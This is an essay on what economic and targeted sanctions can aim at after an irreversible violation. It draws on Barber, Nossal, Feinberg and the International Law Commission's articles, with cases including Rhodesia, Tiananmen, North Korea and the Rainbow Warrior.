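# Punishment and Norm Signaling as Aims of Sanctions That Cannot Reverse a Violation

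## What sanctions can aim at once an act is done

Sanctions are penalties that one state or group of states (the sender) imposes on another (the target) for conduct it objects to. Most are economic. Elliott and Hufbauer's encyclopedia entry *Sanctions* defines economic sanctions as the deliberate withdrawal by governments, or the threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations, where "customary" means the level that would probably have continued otherwise. A sender can stop buying the target's exports, stop selling it things it needs, cut off aid and loans, or freeze bank accounts and other assets that the target keeps abroad. According to the United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions*, the Security Council last imposed a comprehensive embargo in 1994, and its newer sanctions fall on particular people, armed groups, industries or regions rather than whole countries.

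Governments and scholars usually judge sanctions by whether the target gave in. In *Evaluating the success of international sanctions*, Jones and Portela (2020) object that researchers argued about success rates for decades before carefully asking what sanctions were for. That question matters most when the target cannot undo what it did. A government that has shot down an airliner can apologize and pay compensation, but it cannot bring the passengers back. If compliance were the only measure, any penalty for the shooting would fail from the start. Senders impose such penalties anyway, at a cost to themselves, which raises the question of what they can hope to achieve.

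### Compellence, deterrence and constraint

Compellence is pressure meant to make a target do something, or stop or undo what it is doing. Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, traces the term to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who needed a companion word for deterrence. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target, or other states, from a future act. Successful compellence is easier to observe than successful deterrence because the target visibly changes course, for example by releasing a prisoner or withdrawing troops. A state that held back out of fear is hard to distinguish from one that never meant to act.

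Constraint differs from both because it denies the target resources whether or not the target changes its policy. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies froze Kuwait's foreign assets to keep Saddam Hussein from plundering them, as Elliott and Hufbauer recount. The freeze worked without Iraq's agreement. Nossal makes the same distinction in criminal law, where it makes little sense to call a convict deterred if he cannot repeat his crime because he is in prison. Between states, a government is constrained if it cannot get the parts for a second weapon, and deterred if it has the parts but does not use them because it fears the consequences.

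Deterrence is an awkward rationale for sanctioning an act already done. If the sender threatened a penalty beforehand, the threat failed. Carrying it out now can deter only indirectly, by making the next threat more believable to the same target or to others watching.

### Three kinds of violation

What a sanction can achieve depends on whether the violation is still going on when the sanction is imposed. From 1983 to 1986, Australia withheld uranium from France because France would not stop testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific. Compellence was at least a coherent aim because the tests were continuing, but the embargo went badly. Elliott and Hufbauer report that the price of uranium oxide fell by nearly half in 1984, that France replaced the lost supply for less than the price in its Australian contract, and that the Australian government paid Queensland Mines $26 million for uranium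 the company had contracted to sell to France.

Other acts are finished, but the target can still reverse their effects. Iraqi forces had already taken Kuwait when the UN imposed its embargo on Iraq in August 1990, but they could still leave, and the embargo's stated goal was to make them do so. Elliott and Hufbauer thought the embargo would probably have succeeded within a year to eighteen months, but the 1991 war left that forecast untested.

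No later change of policy could undo the Chinese government's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but the United States, Japan and European countries still imposed sanctions on China. Elliott and Hufbauer think these governments mainly wanted to satisfy their own publics, make a moral and historical statement and warn future offenders, and that the effect on China itself was "almost secondary". They present this as obvious and quote no officials to support it, so it is better taken as an informed judgment than as a finding about motives. Still, these aims make sense when nobody can restore what was lost.

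A completed violation is a forbidden act that is finished and whose result nobody can reliably undo. Whether a violation is complete depends on how the act is described. Each French nuclear test was complete once the device went off, but the series could still be stopped. Iraq could return the territory it had taken, but it could not bring back the people who had been killed. An agreement banning some kind of AI development would raise the same problem if a state finished the forbidden work, because the developers could copy the system and would keep what they had learned in building it.

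After a violation is complete, a sender might still try to compel related concessions, such as compensation, inspections or a promise not to help others do the same. If the target refuses all of these however severe the sanctions, compellence cannot work, and any case for a penalty has to rest on constraining the target, on influencing other audiences, or on the idea that the target deserves it.

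### Barber's three objectives

In a 1979 article in *International Affairs*, the political scientist James Barber proposed a way to classify these aims. As Jones and Portela describe it, his scheme groups a sanction's objectives by the audience they concern.

Primary objectives are to make the target change its behavior and meet the sender's declared demands. Secondary objectives concern the sender's own public. A government may want to show voters that it is willing and able to act, or to head off criticism. Tertiary objectives concern the international system, where a sender may want to uphold a general pattern of conduct among states or support a particular institution, such as the League of Nations.

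Barber did not work out in detail how primary, secondary and tertiary objectives relate, but he argued that a sender can achieve the second and third without the first. For completed violations, this is the argument that matters. A government that wants to show voters it will act has done so once it acts, regardless of how the target later responds. Barber thought sanctions fulfilled some of these functions almost automatically, so an observer could judge their success fairly easily. For various other domestic and international aims, he thought it impossible to say whether a sanction had succeeded.

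A sender may not need compliance to strengthen an institution, but a sanction that fails in public can weaken it. In 1935 the League of Nations declared a boycott of Mussolini's Italy over the attack on Ethiopia. According to a Time magazine article from the 1960s, half a dozen non-fascist countries, including the United States, ignored the boycott from the beginning, and the League gave it up after eight months, which left Mussolini's regime stronger and ended the League's remaining effectiveness. Barber uses support for the League as an example of a tertiary objective, and the boycott failed to achieve either that or its primary objective. It is hard to tell from one case what did the damage, which may have come from Italy's defiance or from the senders' own patchy enforcement and early surrender.

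### Britain and Rhodesia

Barber knew the case of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, especially well. It was a British colony governed by a white minority that would not give up its political and economic dominance. On November 11, 1965, Ian Smith's government issued a unilateral declaration of independence, usually known as UDI. The Security Council responded with Resolution 217, which, as SOAS's *Do sanctions work?* recounts, called on UN members to cut economic ties. Britain had already decided to impose sanctions rather than use force. Barber later presented an Open University program about that decision, in which a former Commonwealth Office official and the Commonwealth secretary of 1965 explained the reasoning and described a split in the cabinet.

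In *South Africa*, an article on the motives behind sanctions, Cooper applies the three objectives to Britain's sanctions on Rhodesia. The primary objective was to return Rhodesia to the Crown and to constitutional legality. The secondary objective was to counter attacks from domestic opposition parties. The tertiary objective was to protect Britain's standing in the Commonwealth and the United Nations, where newly independent African states were watching how Britain would respond to a white government in revolt.

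In their first years, the sanctions on Rhodesia did poorly against their primary objective. The sociologist Johan Galtung, in *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), reported estimates from January 1966 of how far other countries were cutting their trade. Export sanctions were 70 percent effective for West Germany, 60 percent for France and 45 percent for the United States. The figure was zero for South Africa and the Portuguese territories, Rhodesia's friends in the region. It was also zero for Malawi and only 30 percent for Zambia, which Galtung thought were more worried about their own fragile economies than about punishing Smith. Oil covered only 27 percent of Rhodesia's energy needs, which limited the effect of the oil embargo, seemingly the strongest measure. By February 1966, according to a South African newspaper he cites, some 150,000 liters of gasoline a day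 were arriving by road, about half of normal consumption.

Hawkins (1967), an economist in Rhodesia, concluded in *The Rhodesian economy under sanctions* that sanctions had neither brought down the government nor depressed the economy as far as the senders intended, and he saw signs of new growth. Elliott and Hufbauer attribute much of this failure to how slowly Britain and then the UN tightened the measures, which gave the regime time to smuggle and to make at home what it could no longer import. The regime lasted more than a decade. The senders lifted the sanctions during the transition of 1979, and independence followed in 1980. Mlambo writes that the sanctions' role in bringing Smith's side to the final negotiations remains very controversial.

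The domestic objective is harder to judge. Barber's Open University program took up the proposition that foreign policy responds more to the internal dynamics of decision-making than to external problems. That would fit a divided cabinet in 1965, for which sanctions were a way to act short of war. Cooper offers no evidence that sanctions quieted the opposition, and doubts that anyone can confidently assess them against such open-ended motives.

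There is a little more evidence about the international objective. Cooper writes that its weight grew over time, as Rhodesia became everybody's issue and the lines between the three kinds of objective blurred. Jones and Portela go further, arguing that Britain did not expect to force a transition to majority rule at all and imposed sanctions to satisfy outraged African opinion and forestall Soviet involvement. Some evidence from the time seems to conflict with this. Galtung discusses how Prime Minister Harold Wilson thought Rhodesia could be made to comply. He also quotes an oil expert, whose report the UN Secretary-General circulated, predicting that the economy would feel the embargo by mid-1966 and that the regime would come under pressure. The two accounts may both be right, since Britain could have hoped for a return to legality without expecting a change as large as majority rule.

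The UN did impose sanctions on Rhodesia, the earlier of only two UN sanctions regimes that Elliott and Hufbauer count before 1990. This is some evidence that Britain and others obtained a collective condemnation while Smith was still defying them, but not that the condemnation changed what other governments did. The case also differs from a completed violation because Rhodesia could have reversed its declaration of independence at any time. That gave the senders a reason to keep up the pressure that they would not have had if the declaration had been irreversible.

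### Whether the target comes first

Jones and Portela dislike calling some aims of sanctions "primary" because the word can mean first in importance as well as first in a list. Following Margaret Doxey, an earlier scholar of sanctions, they argue that a fixed ranking of aims often does not match what senders want. During the Falklands War of 1982, for example, members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina chiefly to side with Britain rather than to coerce Buenos Aires. Jones and Portela prefer the terms target-related, sender-related and system-related goals.

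The objection is stronger against the labels than against Barber, who by Jones and Portela's account allowed that the importance of each objective could vary over time. Cooper describes such a shift in the sanctions against South Africa. He argues that domestic politics in the sender countries began to outweigh the other objectives from about mid-1984. The Democratic Party in the United States took up the cause after losing the 1984 presidential election, Republicans also needed votes, and support for sanctions became bipartisan.

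A Cato Institute analysis of American foreign policy sanctions reverses the usual ranking, concluding that their chief purpose is to send signals rather than to exert economic leverage. It starts from the puzzle of why Washington keeps imposing sanctions that achieve so little. But poor results alone cannot reveal a purpose, because governments sometimes fail to get what they want. To show that a government ranked condemnation above compliance, one would want to know what its officials expected at the time, and Jones and Portela admit that governments rarely put all their motives on record.

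Jones and Portela also point out that the aims can interfere with each other. If a target's leaders think the sanctions are there to please voters in the sender's country, they have little reason to give in, because they will not expect concessions to bring relief. This problem disappears when the violation is complete and the target will not comply in any case, but another danger grows. If announcing a sanction is enough to send a signal, a sender can claim success for any sanction, and Jones and Portela worry that a longer list of goals will become a way to excuse measures that cause suffering and gain nothing from the target. When compliance can no longer be the goal, a sender can justify sanctions only by the other goals on that list, so it should say which audience it hoped to influence and what it wanted that audience to do.

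### Other schemes, and the place of retribution

Barber's is one of several attempts to list what sanctions are for. Galtung had named two purposes in 1967, to punish the target by depriving it of something of value and to make it comply with certain norms. He also wrote of an "expressive function", by which the sender uses sanctions to show its disapproval publicly. In 1986 James Lindsay listed five goals: compliance, deterrence, subversion (removing or weakening the target's government), symbolism for an international audience and symbolism for a domestic one. More recently the political scientist Francesco Giumelli divided the purposes of sanctions into coercing, constraining and signaling. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues used the same division in their study of UN targeted sanctions, and the United Nations University bases its definition on it.

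The schemes overlap, but the matches below are approximate. A dash means that the scheme does not treat the aim as a separate category.

| Aim | Barber, 1979 | Galtung, 1967 | Lindsay, 1986 | Giumelli; Biersteker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target's policy | Primary | Compliance | Compliance | Coerce |
| Weaken or remove its government | – | – | Subversion | Coerce or constrain |
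| Deny it resources | – | Only as a form of punishment | – | Constrain |
| Discourage later violations | Tertiary, by implication | – | Deterrence | Signal, in part |
| Show disapproval abroad | Tertiary | Expressive function | International symbolism | Signal |
| Answer the sender's own public | Secondary | – | Domestic symbolism | – |
| Return harm for a wrong | – | "Punish", then set aside | – | – |

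For completed violations, the newest division has an advantage over Barber's because it treats constraint as a separate category. Barber's scheme would class denying a target materials for its next weapon as an aim concerning the target, even though it has nothing to do with compliance. However, "signal" combines audiences that Barber separated, and a message to voters may call for quite different sanctions than a message to a government considering the same violation. The United Nations University adds that researchers have hardly studied how sanctions send messages about norms, the shared expectations of how states ought to behave.

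The bottom row, retribution, is nearly empty. Retribution is harm imposed because a wrong was done, regardless of what the harm achieves, and only Galtung's list comes close to including it. Accounts of how he treated the idea conflict. Jones and Portela write that he measured success by the deprivation inflicted as well as by compliance. Nossal, however, quotes him announcing that he would "disregard the punishment aspect" and treat sanctions only as a way to make other states comply. The quotation is strong evidence, at least of what Galtung set out to study.

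Official guidance more openly includes punishment among the aims of sanctions. The University of Queensland's *What are sanctions?*, for instance, lists three objectives, which are to limit the harm from a situation, to influence those responsible for it and to penalize them. Elliott and Hufbauer compare the motives for sanctions with the purposes of criminal law (to punish, to deter and to rehabilitate) and remark that an institution may be satisfied with punishment and deterrence even when rehabilitation fails. But they also think that simple punishment is rarely a sender's main aim.

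These schemes probably omit retribution partly because they classify sanctions by the result a sender wants to bring about, and retribution, which responds to a past act, is not such a result. Nossal argues that senders still seek retribution.

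## Moral and legal arguments for punishing states

Nossal starts from the Latin word *sanctio*, which meant the penalty for breaking a law or decree, especially one that protected something sacred. He thinks modern sanctions keep two features of this meaning. A sender imposes them because it believes the target has done something morally wrong, and it intends them as punishment. If a government restricts trade only to get a better commercial deal, neither feature is present, so he would call that economic statecraft rather than a sanction.

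Nossal then takes three purposes of punishment from domestic law. Courts punish to compel, as when a judge jails a witness until he agrees to testify. They punish to prevent, by frightening the offender or others, or by making a repeat physically impossible. And they punish to repay a wrong. The success of the first two depends on what people do afterwards, while retribution concerns only the offense. According to Nossal, people give three reasons for retribution: the offender broke the law, he did wrong and deserves a wrong in return, or the community would be endorsing his act if it let it pass. He concludes that retribution always "works", because it takes effect as soon as it hurts the offender, and to the extent that it does. This may explain why governments keep using sanctions despite their poor record of changing behavior. His example is the American sanctions of 1980 against the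 Soviet Union.

Other scholars had noticed the wish to punish but dismissed it as temper or cruelty. Klaus Knorr attributed the American measures against India in January 1972 to a "sheer and petulant desire to punish", and David Baldwin remarked that sadism is rarely a goal of foreign policy. Nossal replies that most punishment happens without anger, and that any emotional relief is a by-product. Punishers respond to a wrong, whereas sadists cause pain for pleasure, even if their victims have done nothing. A librarian who keeps fining a borrower who refuses to return a book is not a sadist, even though the fines are not working.

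The distinction is sound, but it does not show which motive a particular government had. Nossal admits that nobody can observe leaders' thoughts, and that their speeches and memoirs are likely to leave out anything that sounds irrational. His claim that a desire to punish is always part of sanctions follows largely from how he defines them. Foran (2009), in *Why Human Rights Confuse the Sanctions Debate*, cites Nossal's definition as an example of one that includes an ethical argument.

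### Whether guaranteed success is a reason to punish

A sanction that aims to hurt its target succeeds if it hurts the target, but that success does not justify the sanction. A government that set out to burn a billion dollars would also succeed by burning the money, and that would not be a reason to burn it. Nossal is explaining why governments punish, and he says that retribution is impossible to justify normatively. Justifying retribution requires showing that the harm is good or right in itself.

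Retributivists usually appeal to desert, the idea that wrongdoers ought to suffer in proportion to what they did. People who do not share that intuition will see punishment only as more suffering. The philosopher Herbert Morris gave a fuller argument in *Persons and Punishment* (1968). He argued that rules benefit everyone because everyone accepts the burden of obeying them, so a person who breaks the rules while still benefiting from them gains an unfair advantage, and punishment removes that advantage. This argument fits treaties fairly well. If ten states give up a technology and an eleventh builds it, the eleventh has gained from the others' restraint. But after a completed violation, the violator keeps the advantage, and a trade sanction takes away something else. It is hard to say how much lost trade would offset the advantage.

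Retribution can also fail as retribution, despite Nossal's "always." Australia's uranium embargo, for instance, left France with cheaper fuel. Harm that falls on someone other than the wrongdoer is not retribution either. The harm should also bear some relation to the gravity of the act. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights* includes the complaint that policymakers were supposed to choose among targeted measures according to the severity of the offense, but that Western leaders have often imposed all of them at once. A sender that claims to be giving a state what it deserves should be able to say how much punishment that is and why more would be excessive.

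### Why condemnation might need a penalty

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, gave a different account of punishment in his 1965 essay *The Expressive Function of Punishment*. He noticed that a parking fine and a prison sentence both hurt, but only the prison sentence condemns the offender. In his view, legal punishment combines "hard treatment", such as confinement or loss of money, with an expression of the community's resentment and disapproval. Nossal relies on this distinction when he writes that sanctions involve both concrete harm to the target and a public statement that it did wrong.

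Feinberg illustrated one of the functions of condemnation with a dispute between two states. A military plane from one country fires on another country's plane over international waters, and the second country demands that the first punish its pilot. If the first government punishes him, it makes clear that he acted without its approval. If it refuses, it appears to stand behind him. Feinberg also thought that a state may seem to accept a crime it leaves unpunished, and that a law nobody enforces starts to look like less than a law. None of this requires the offender to reform. The expressive theory therefore has an advantage over bare retribution when a violation is already complete, because it justifies the penalty by a good it is supposed to produce, which is a public understanding that the rule still holds.

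If the aim of sanctions is to condemn, a sender could condemn in words and leave out the hard treatment. Feinberg considered this possibility for criminal punishment, imagining a solemn public ritual, with music and drama, that would express a community's condemnation without locking anyone up. He answered that hard treatment has become the conventional symbol of condemnation, much as black clothing is of mourning. That describes how people now read penalties, but conventions can change, and being long established is not enough to justify a convention that hurts people.

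States have sometimes accepted public condemnation as the remedy for a violation. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing a photographer. Under a ruling by the UN Secretary-General the following year, France apologized, paid New Zealand $7 million and agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years. It then took both home early. By the time an arbitral tribunal ruled on that second breach in 1990, the three years had run out, and the tribunal held that its public condemnation of France was adequate satisfaction. But both governments had agreed to the tribunal, so its condemnation carried much more weight than a rival's press release would, and France had already paid for the sinking itself.

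A common reply is that words alone do not prove sincerity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions*, a sender that gives up valuable exports shows how seriously it takes the matter. This is a good reason for the sender to accept a loss, but it does not explain why the target should suffer, since a government could also prove its sincerity by compensating victims or paying for better inspections. In later testimony to Canadian legislators, published by openparliament.ca, Nossal made the stronger claim that the message comes from the ability to inflict harm, but he did not explain why.

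One possible explanation is that a sender's conduct can contradict its words. If a government calls an act intolerable and the next day signs a new aid agreement with the state that committed it, observers will discount the speech. Withdrawing cooperation removes the contradiction, and the target loses something as a result. This supports cutting off favors, joint projects and trade connected with the violation, but gives much less support to choosing whatever measures would hurt most. The criminal theorist Andrew von Hirsch gives hard treatment a supporting role, in which the prospect of a penalty gives people who take condemnation seriously but may still be tempted a further, prudential reason to obey. This could apply to other governments that accept the rule, but hardly to a violator that rejects it. It also makes the justification depend partly on deterrence, so the penalty has to deter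 somebody.

### Penalties in the name of a community

Feinberg's theory assumes that the punisher speaks for a community. Wilson and Yao apply a similar idea to states in *International Sanctions as a Primary Institution of International Society*. They belong to the English School, which studies states as members of a society with common rules. They want to reserve the term "international sanctions" for penalties that states impose together, through an international organization, to defend an important norm, so a single government's embargo would not count.

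Wilson and Yao argue that sanctions that cannot reverse a violation still reaffirm international society's basic rules, stigmatize the state that broke them and deter others. They also show which rules matter most. Sanctions hurt the senders too, and attempts to share the cost have not gone well, so the norms that states will accept these losses to defend are probably the ones they hold most firmly. The message is also meant for the senders, since the great powers commit one another to a principle when they vote for a penalty. Wilson and Yao quote an older English School writer, C. A. W. Manning: "the less your indignation, the less my self-restraint". Citing the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research project on UN sanctions, they report that 15 of 23 uses of international sanctions between 1990 and 2013 responded directly to aggressive uses of force.

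North Korea is the most useful example here because nobody can undo a nuclear test. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test in 2006 and widened them after later ones in 2009, 2013 and 2016. The early rounds failed to stop the testing, but they worked better as a statement of the rule, because Russia and China voted for them despite usually being wary of sanctions. China wanted so few changes to the American draft of the 2016 resolution that American officials were surprised. China's consent is evidence of agreement about the norm, but the resolutions also cut off weapons and money, and a government could have voted for them for that reason alone.

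Treating every sanction as proof that states are committed to a norm makes the argument too easy. Wilson and Yao discuss failures as well as successes, including the proposed sanctions on Myanmar in 2007, Zimbabwe in 2008 and Syria in 2017. They also quote another scholar's verdict that law and actual behavior are almost perfectly inconsistent in many parts of the world. Their evidence shows what the Council was willing to declare, but a history of resolutions cannot establish whether other states then hold back, which is the subject of Manning's remark.

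### Who may punish a state

The oldest objection to the idea that states can punish one another comes from Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* he defined punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone it has judged to have broken the law. He considered harm from anyone else an act of hostility. No public authority stands above states, so by this definition they can attack one another but cannot punish. Nossal answers with an older definition from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, for whom punishment is an evil suffered for an evil done. We might well say that a man who overpowers a mugger and beats him has punished the mugger, although the man holds no office.

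Nossal's reply shows that states can intend to punish, but leaves open whether they have a right to. In the mugging example, we might think the man should have stopped once the mugger was on the ground. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers often hold that a right to enforce law requires impartiality and the consent of those subject to the law. A state judging another usually meets neither condition. International lawyers similarly object that punishment implies a superior, while states are formally equal.

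International institutions have some of the features of an authority that can punish states. The League of Nations had written rules and penalties and a body to apply them. Nossal argues that this was punishment, although it was not called that and an Ecuadorian delegate insisted in 1935 that League sanctions had "no punitive intention". The UN Security Council has more power than the League had, because its decisions bind all UN members, and Foran finds that the usual purposes of its sanctions mostly match those of criminal punishment. But the Council is hardly impartial, since its five permanent members can veto any sanction on themselves or their allies.

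A state that signs a treaty setting out a penalty for breach has consented to that penalty in advance, and cannot easily object that its equals are claiming authority over it. The treaty could also let a panel decide whether a breach has occurred, with no single sanctioning state holding a majority. This argument does not apply to a state that never signed.

### Who pays for the punishment

States act through officials, but a trade embargo hurts people who had no say in what those officials did. Foran writes that poor and disenfranchised people bear most of the burden of sanctions, and that citizens of an undemocratic state could almost never be collectively responsible for what it does. The Catholic writers Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers argued that a population may share responsibility if it supports a policy or fails to oppose it when it safely could, citing white South Africans under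 apartheid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even in that case some people opposed the policy, and that children are not responsible for it.

Harm to innocent people is harder to justify when the violation is already complete. The legal scholar Lori Damrosch has argued that senders may knowingly harm innocent people when the sanctions could prevent or stop something as terrible as genocide. That justification no longer applies once the act is over. The Encyclopedia concludes that sanctions against whole populations, judged purely as punishment, are straightforwardly wrong. Most writers who judge sanctions by just war standards go further and find no just cause for punitive sanctions of any kind, though critics doubt that rules made for war fit measures like asset freezes. Deterring later violations might still justify some harm to bystanders, but the sender would need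 evidence that the sanctions will deter them.

Targeted sanctions are the usual way to avoid punishing people who had no part in a violation. A sender can freeze the foreign accounts of the officials who ordered it, ban them from traveling or cut off the laboratories that carried it out. Such sanctions may still convey condemnation of the state. Hofer (2019), in *The Efficacy of Targeted Sanctions in Enforcing Compliance with International Law*, points out that governments tend to treat sanctions on their officials as sanctions on the state. Russia answered measures against Russian individuals and companies by banning farm products from the countries that imposed them, and Venezuela expelled Canada's chargé d'affaires. If a state sees targeted sanctions as condemnation of itself, the sender has little need to hurt the wider population to express that condemnation.

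Targeting still has limits. Officials may keep no money abroad, and sanctions on a whole sector of the economy can do broad damage even when senders call them targeted. Hofer argues in a later article, summarized in the Fordham International Law Journal's *49 Years of Impactful Scholarship*, that the human harm from such sectoral sanctions undermines the American and European claim to be upholding norms. It is also easier to justify making a state pay compensation than making its people suffer, because taxpayers routinely cover their government's debts without being considered guilty.

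### Selective condemnation

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people. Western leaders called it murder and imposed sanctions. When an American cruiser shot down Iran Air flight 655 in July 1988, killing 290 people, Western governments called it a tragic accident, and Iran's demand for sanctions on the United States got no international support. Nossal compares the two cases in a footnote. The circumstances differed, and intent matters to blame, but it is hard to believe that the shooter's identity made no difference. Nossal also lists states that sent troops uninvited into other countries between 1975 and 1983, including Indonesia in East Timor and the United States in Grenada, and observes that the US government seemed to consider only some of these invasions wrong.

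The same criticism applies to newer sanctions. *Unilateral human rights sanctions* (Silingardi, 2026) examines laws modeled on the American Global Magnitsky Act of 2016, which lets the US government freeze the assets of foreigners it holds responsible for serious abuses and deny them visas. It concludes that governments apply these laws selectively, and that the laws serve more to condemn and stigmatize than to reliably change behavior. Wilson and Yao concede that a small group of great powers largely decides what counts as intolerable.

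A retributivist can answer that a murderer does not become innocent because another murderer went free. If the target did wrong, it deserves its penalty, and the unfairness is that other wrongdoers escaped theirs. This is a fair reply, but it helps the expressive theory much less. A penalty that senders impose only on their enemies does not clearly convey "do not do this", because observers may take it to mean "do not oppose us". A state on good terms with the senders would then learn that it can safely break the rule. To convey that the act itself is forbidden, a sender would have to punish an ally for the same act or commit in advance to doing so. It could also define the violation precisely enough that others can check whether it treats similar cases alike.

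### Targets that reject the stigma

Hofer describes three ways a condemned state can respond, drawing on the international relations scholar Rebecca Adler-Nissen, who adapted the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma. The state can accept the label and change its conduct. Senders often assume this response, expecting the state to feel shame and want to return to good standing. The state can also accept the norm but deny having broken it, or take on the role of the deviant with pride and try to turn the stigma back on the senders. Powerful states are more likely to resist, and so are states that dispute the norm or the senders' moral standing. Earlier clashes matter too, and Hofer suggests that Iran's or Zimbabwe's long history of tension with Western powers would shape how it responds to their disapproval.

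She also expects punishment to cause resentment, because it places the sender above the target. Anger tends to come out at once, but resentment can last until the target finds a good moment to reverse the situation. She argues from sociology and psychology and presents her essay as an invitation to research, without measuring how often any of this happens.

This objection is much weaker when the target would never comply anyway. A sender that has given up on changing the target's behavior does not need the target to feel ashamed, and its condemnation can still reach other governments, but they have to find it legitimate. Hofer notes that states disagree about unilateral sanctions, and that governments which think a measure unfair may support the target and help it evade the restrictions. Sanctions meant to show universal support for a rule would then reveal that many governments do not support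 it. A resentful target may also refuse to cooperate on other matters the sender cares about, including any dangers the violation has increased.

### Inducement rather than punishment in law

Governments often deny that they are punishing anyone. According to Tilahun and Okafor's *Humanizing Economic Sanctions*, the European Union, Denmark and Ireland each told a UN rapporteur that EU sanctions "are not punitive or retaliatory in nature". Diplomatic tact may partly explain these denials, but governments also have a legal reason to make them.

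The main text is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat many of them as a statement of customary law. They cover countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of an obligation to it. Suspending a trade agreement might be one. Under Article 49, the injured state may take countermeasures only to induce the other state to meet its obligations. Hofer recounts that Roberto Ago, one of the Commission's special rapporteurs, initially defined sanctions as punitive, and that the last rapporteur, James Crawford, tried to keep countermeasures from being used to punish.

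Even if countermeasures exist to induce compliance, they can have a place after a violation is complete, because the responsible state still has duties under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. It must make full reparation, which can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation where that is possible. Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money. Satisfaction covers any remaining injury through an acknowledgment of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, and it may not humiliate the state that gives it. Where circumstances require, the state must also offer assurances that it will not repeat the act. In its commentary, the Commission says that states may use countermeasures to seek reparation after a breach has ended, because otherwise a state could escape them by completing the breach.

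A sender can therefore impose countermeasures on a state that has completed a violation and refuses to make amends. The articles do not require the pressure to have any chance of working, and they set no time limit. They do require the sender to stop if the target meets its remaining obligations. A government that announced a penalty for a fixed ten years, whatever the target did, would be punishing the target and could not defend the penalty as a countermeasure.

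Senders also face a difficulty when a violation makes every other state less safe without causing a loss that anyone can price. Their claims are then mostly for an apology and assurances, which support only modest measures. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state which had stopped its wrongful act and offered compensation could properly face countermeasures just for failing to apologize. The senders may have a stronger claim if the treaty prohibits keeping or using something as well as building it, because the breach then continues for as long as the violator does either, and they can demand that it stop. Under Article 14, an act without a continuing character is over at the moment it happens, even if its effects last, so if the treaty prohibits only building the thing, the breach may end once it exists.

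### Limits on the response

Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the act and the rights at stake. The International Law Commission's commentary also treats proportionality as a test of a measure's purpose, since a disproportionate measure may be punitive. The International Court of Justice applied the limit in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. It found that Hungary had wrongly abandoned its part of a joint project, but that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting most of the river's water for its own use.

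Countermeasures must also, as far as possible, leave the sender able to resume its obligations later. A sender can suspend an airline's landing rights or freeze a central bank's deposits and restore them afterwards. If it confiscates the deposits and spends them, restoring them becomes much harder, and lawyers disagree about whether the articles on state responsibility could ever permit that. So a sender cannot lawfully answer an irreversible violation with an equally irreversible penalty, at least not as a countermeasure. Some responses are prohibited altogether. *State Responsibility for Targeted Sanctions* (2019) lists breaches of the ban on using force, of human rights and humanitarian duties, and of peremptory norms, which states may not set aside by agreement.

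The same work notes that the target must have owed the broken obligation to the state that reacts. This is simple when two states have a treaty with each other, but less so when a breach offends a whole community of states and one with no particular injury wants to respond. In 2001 the Commission left open whether such a state may do so. White, in *Autonomous and Collective Sanctions in the International Legal Order*, argues that individual states have no general right to impose sanctions beyond such limited self-help, while Britain and the United States claim a broader one. The right to respond is clearer for disarmament treaties, because under Article 42 every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission gives disarmament as an example, since each state disarms only on condition that the rest do.

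### Suspending the treaty

The other parties to a treaty that the target broke can also stop performing it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this after a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has many parties, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as in disarmament, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. These rules do not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties.

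Article 60 rests on the idea that a state need not keep a bargain the other side has broken, so it applies even if the violator cannot undo the breach and the other parties are not trying to induce compliance. But suspension is an awkward penalty for violating a ban. If the remaining parties suspend a ban on a dangerous weapon, they become free to build it themselves, and the agreement they wanted to protect is gone. They would do better to suspend only what the violator gained from the treaty, such as access to shared technology or a seat on its governing council, and keep observing the ban among themselves. This works only if the treaty gave its members benefits worth losing.

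### Penalties outside the rules on countermeasures

The limits on countermeasures apply only to acts that would otherwise be illegal. Retorsion is the legal term for unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, expelling diplomats, refusing visas or calling off a joint research program. As White explains, retorsion need not even respond to a breach. A sender therefore need not show that it is trying to induce the target to do anything, and can openly say it is condemning or punishing the target. How much harm it can do this way depends on what it has already promised. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed not to restrict one another's trade at will, so a broad embargo between them usually needs a legal defense, often an exception for essential security interests.

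Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may order members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it need not find that anyone broke the law. White stresses that the Council's sanctions primarily serve peace. The Council can therefore act on the danger that a completed violation creates. In 1991, after the war had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, it kept sanctions on Iraq and tied them to disarmament, inspections and payment for war damage. A permanent member's veto limits the Council much more firmly than legal rules do. Foran considers several legal limits, including an implied duty of proportionality, and finds them weak in practice because the Council itself decides how they apply.

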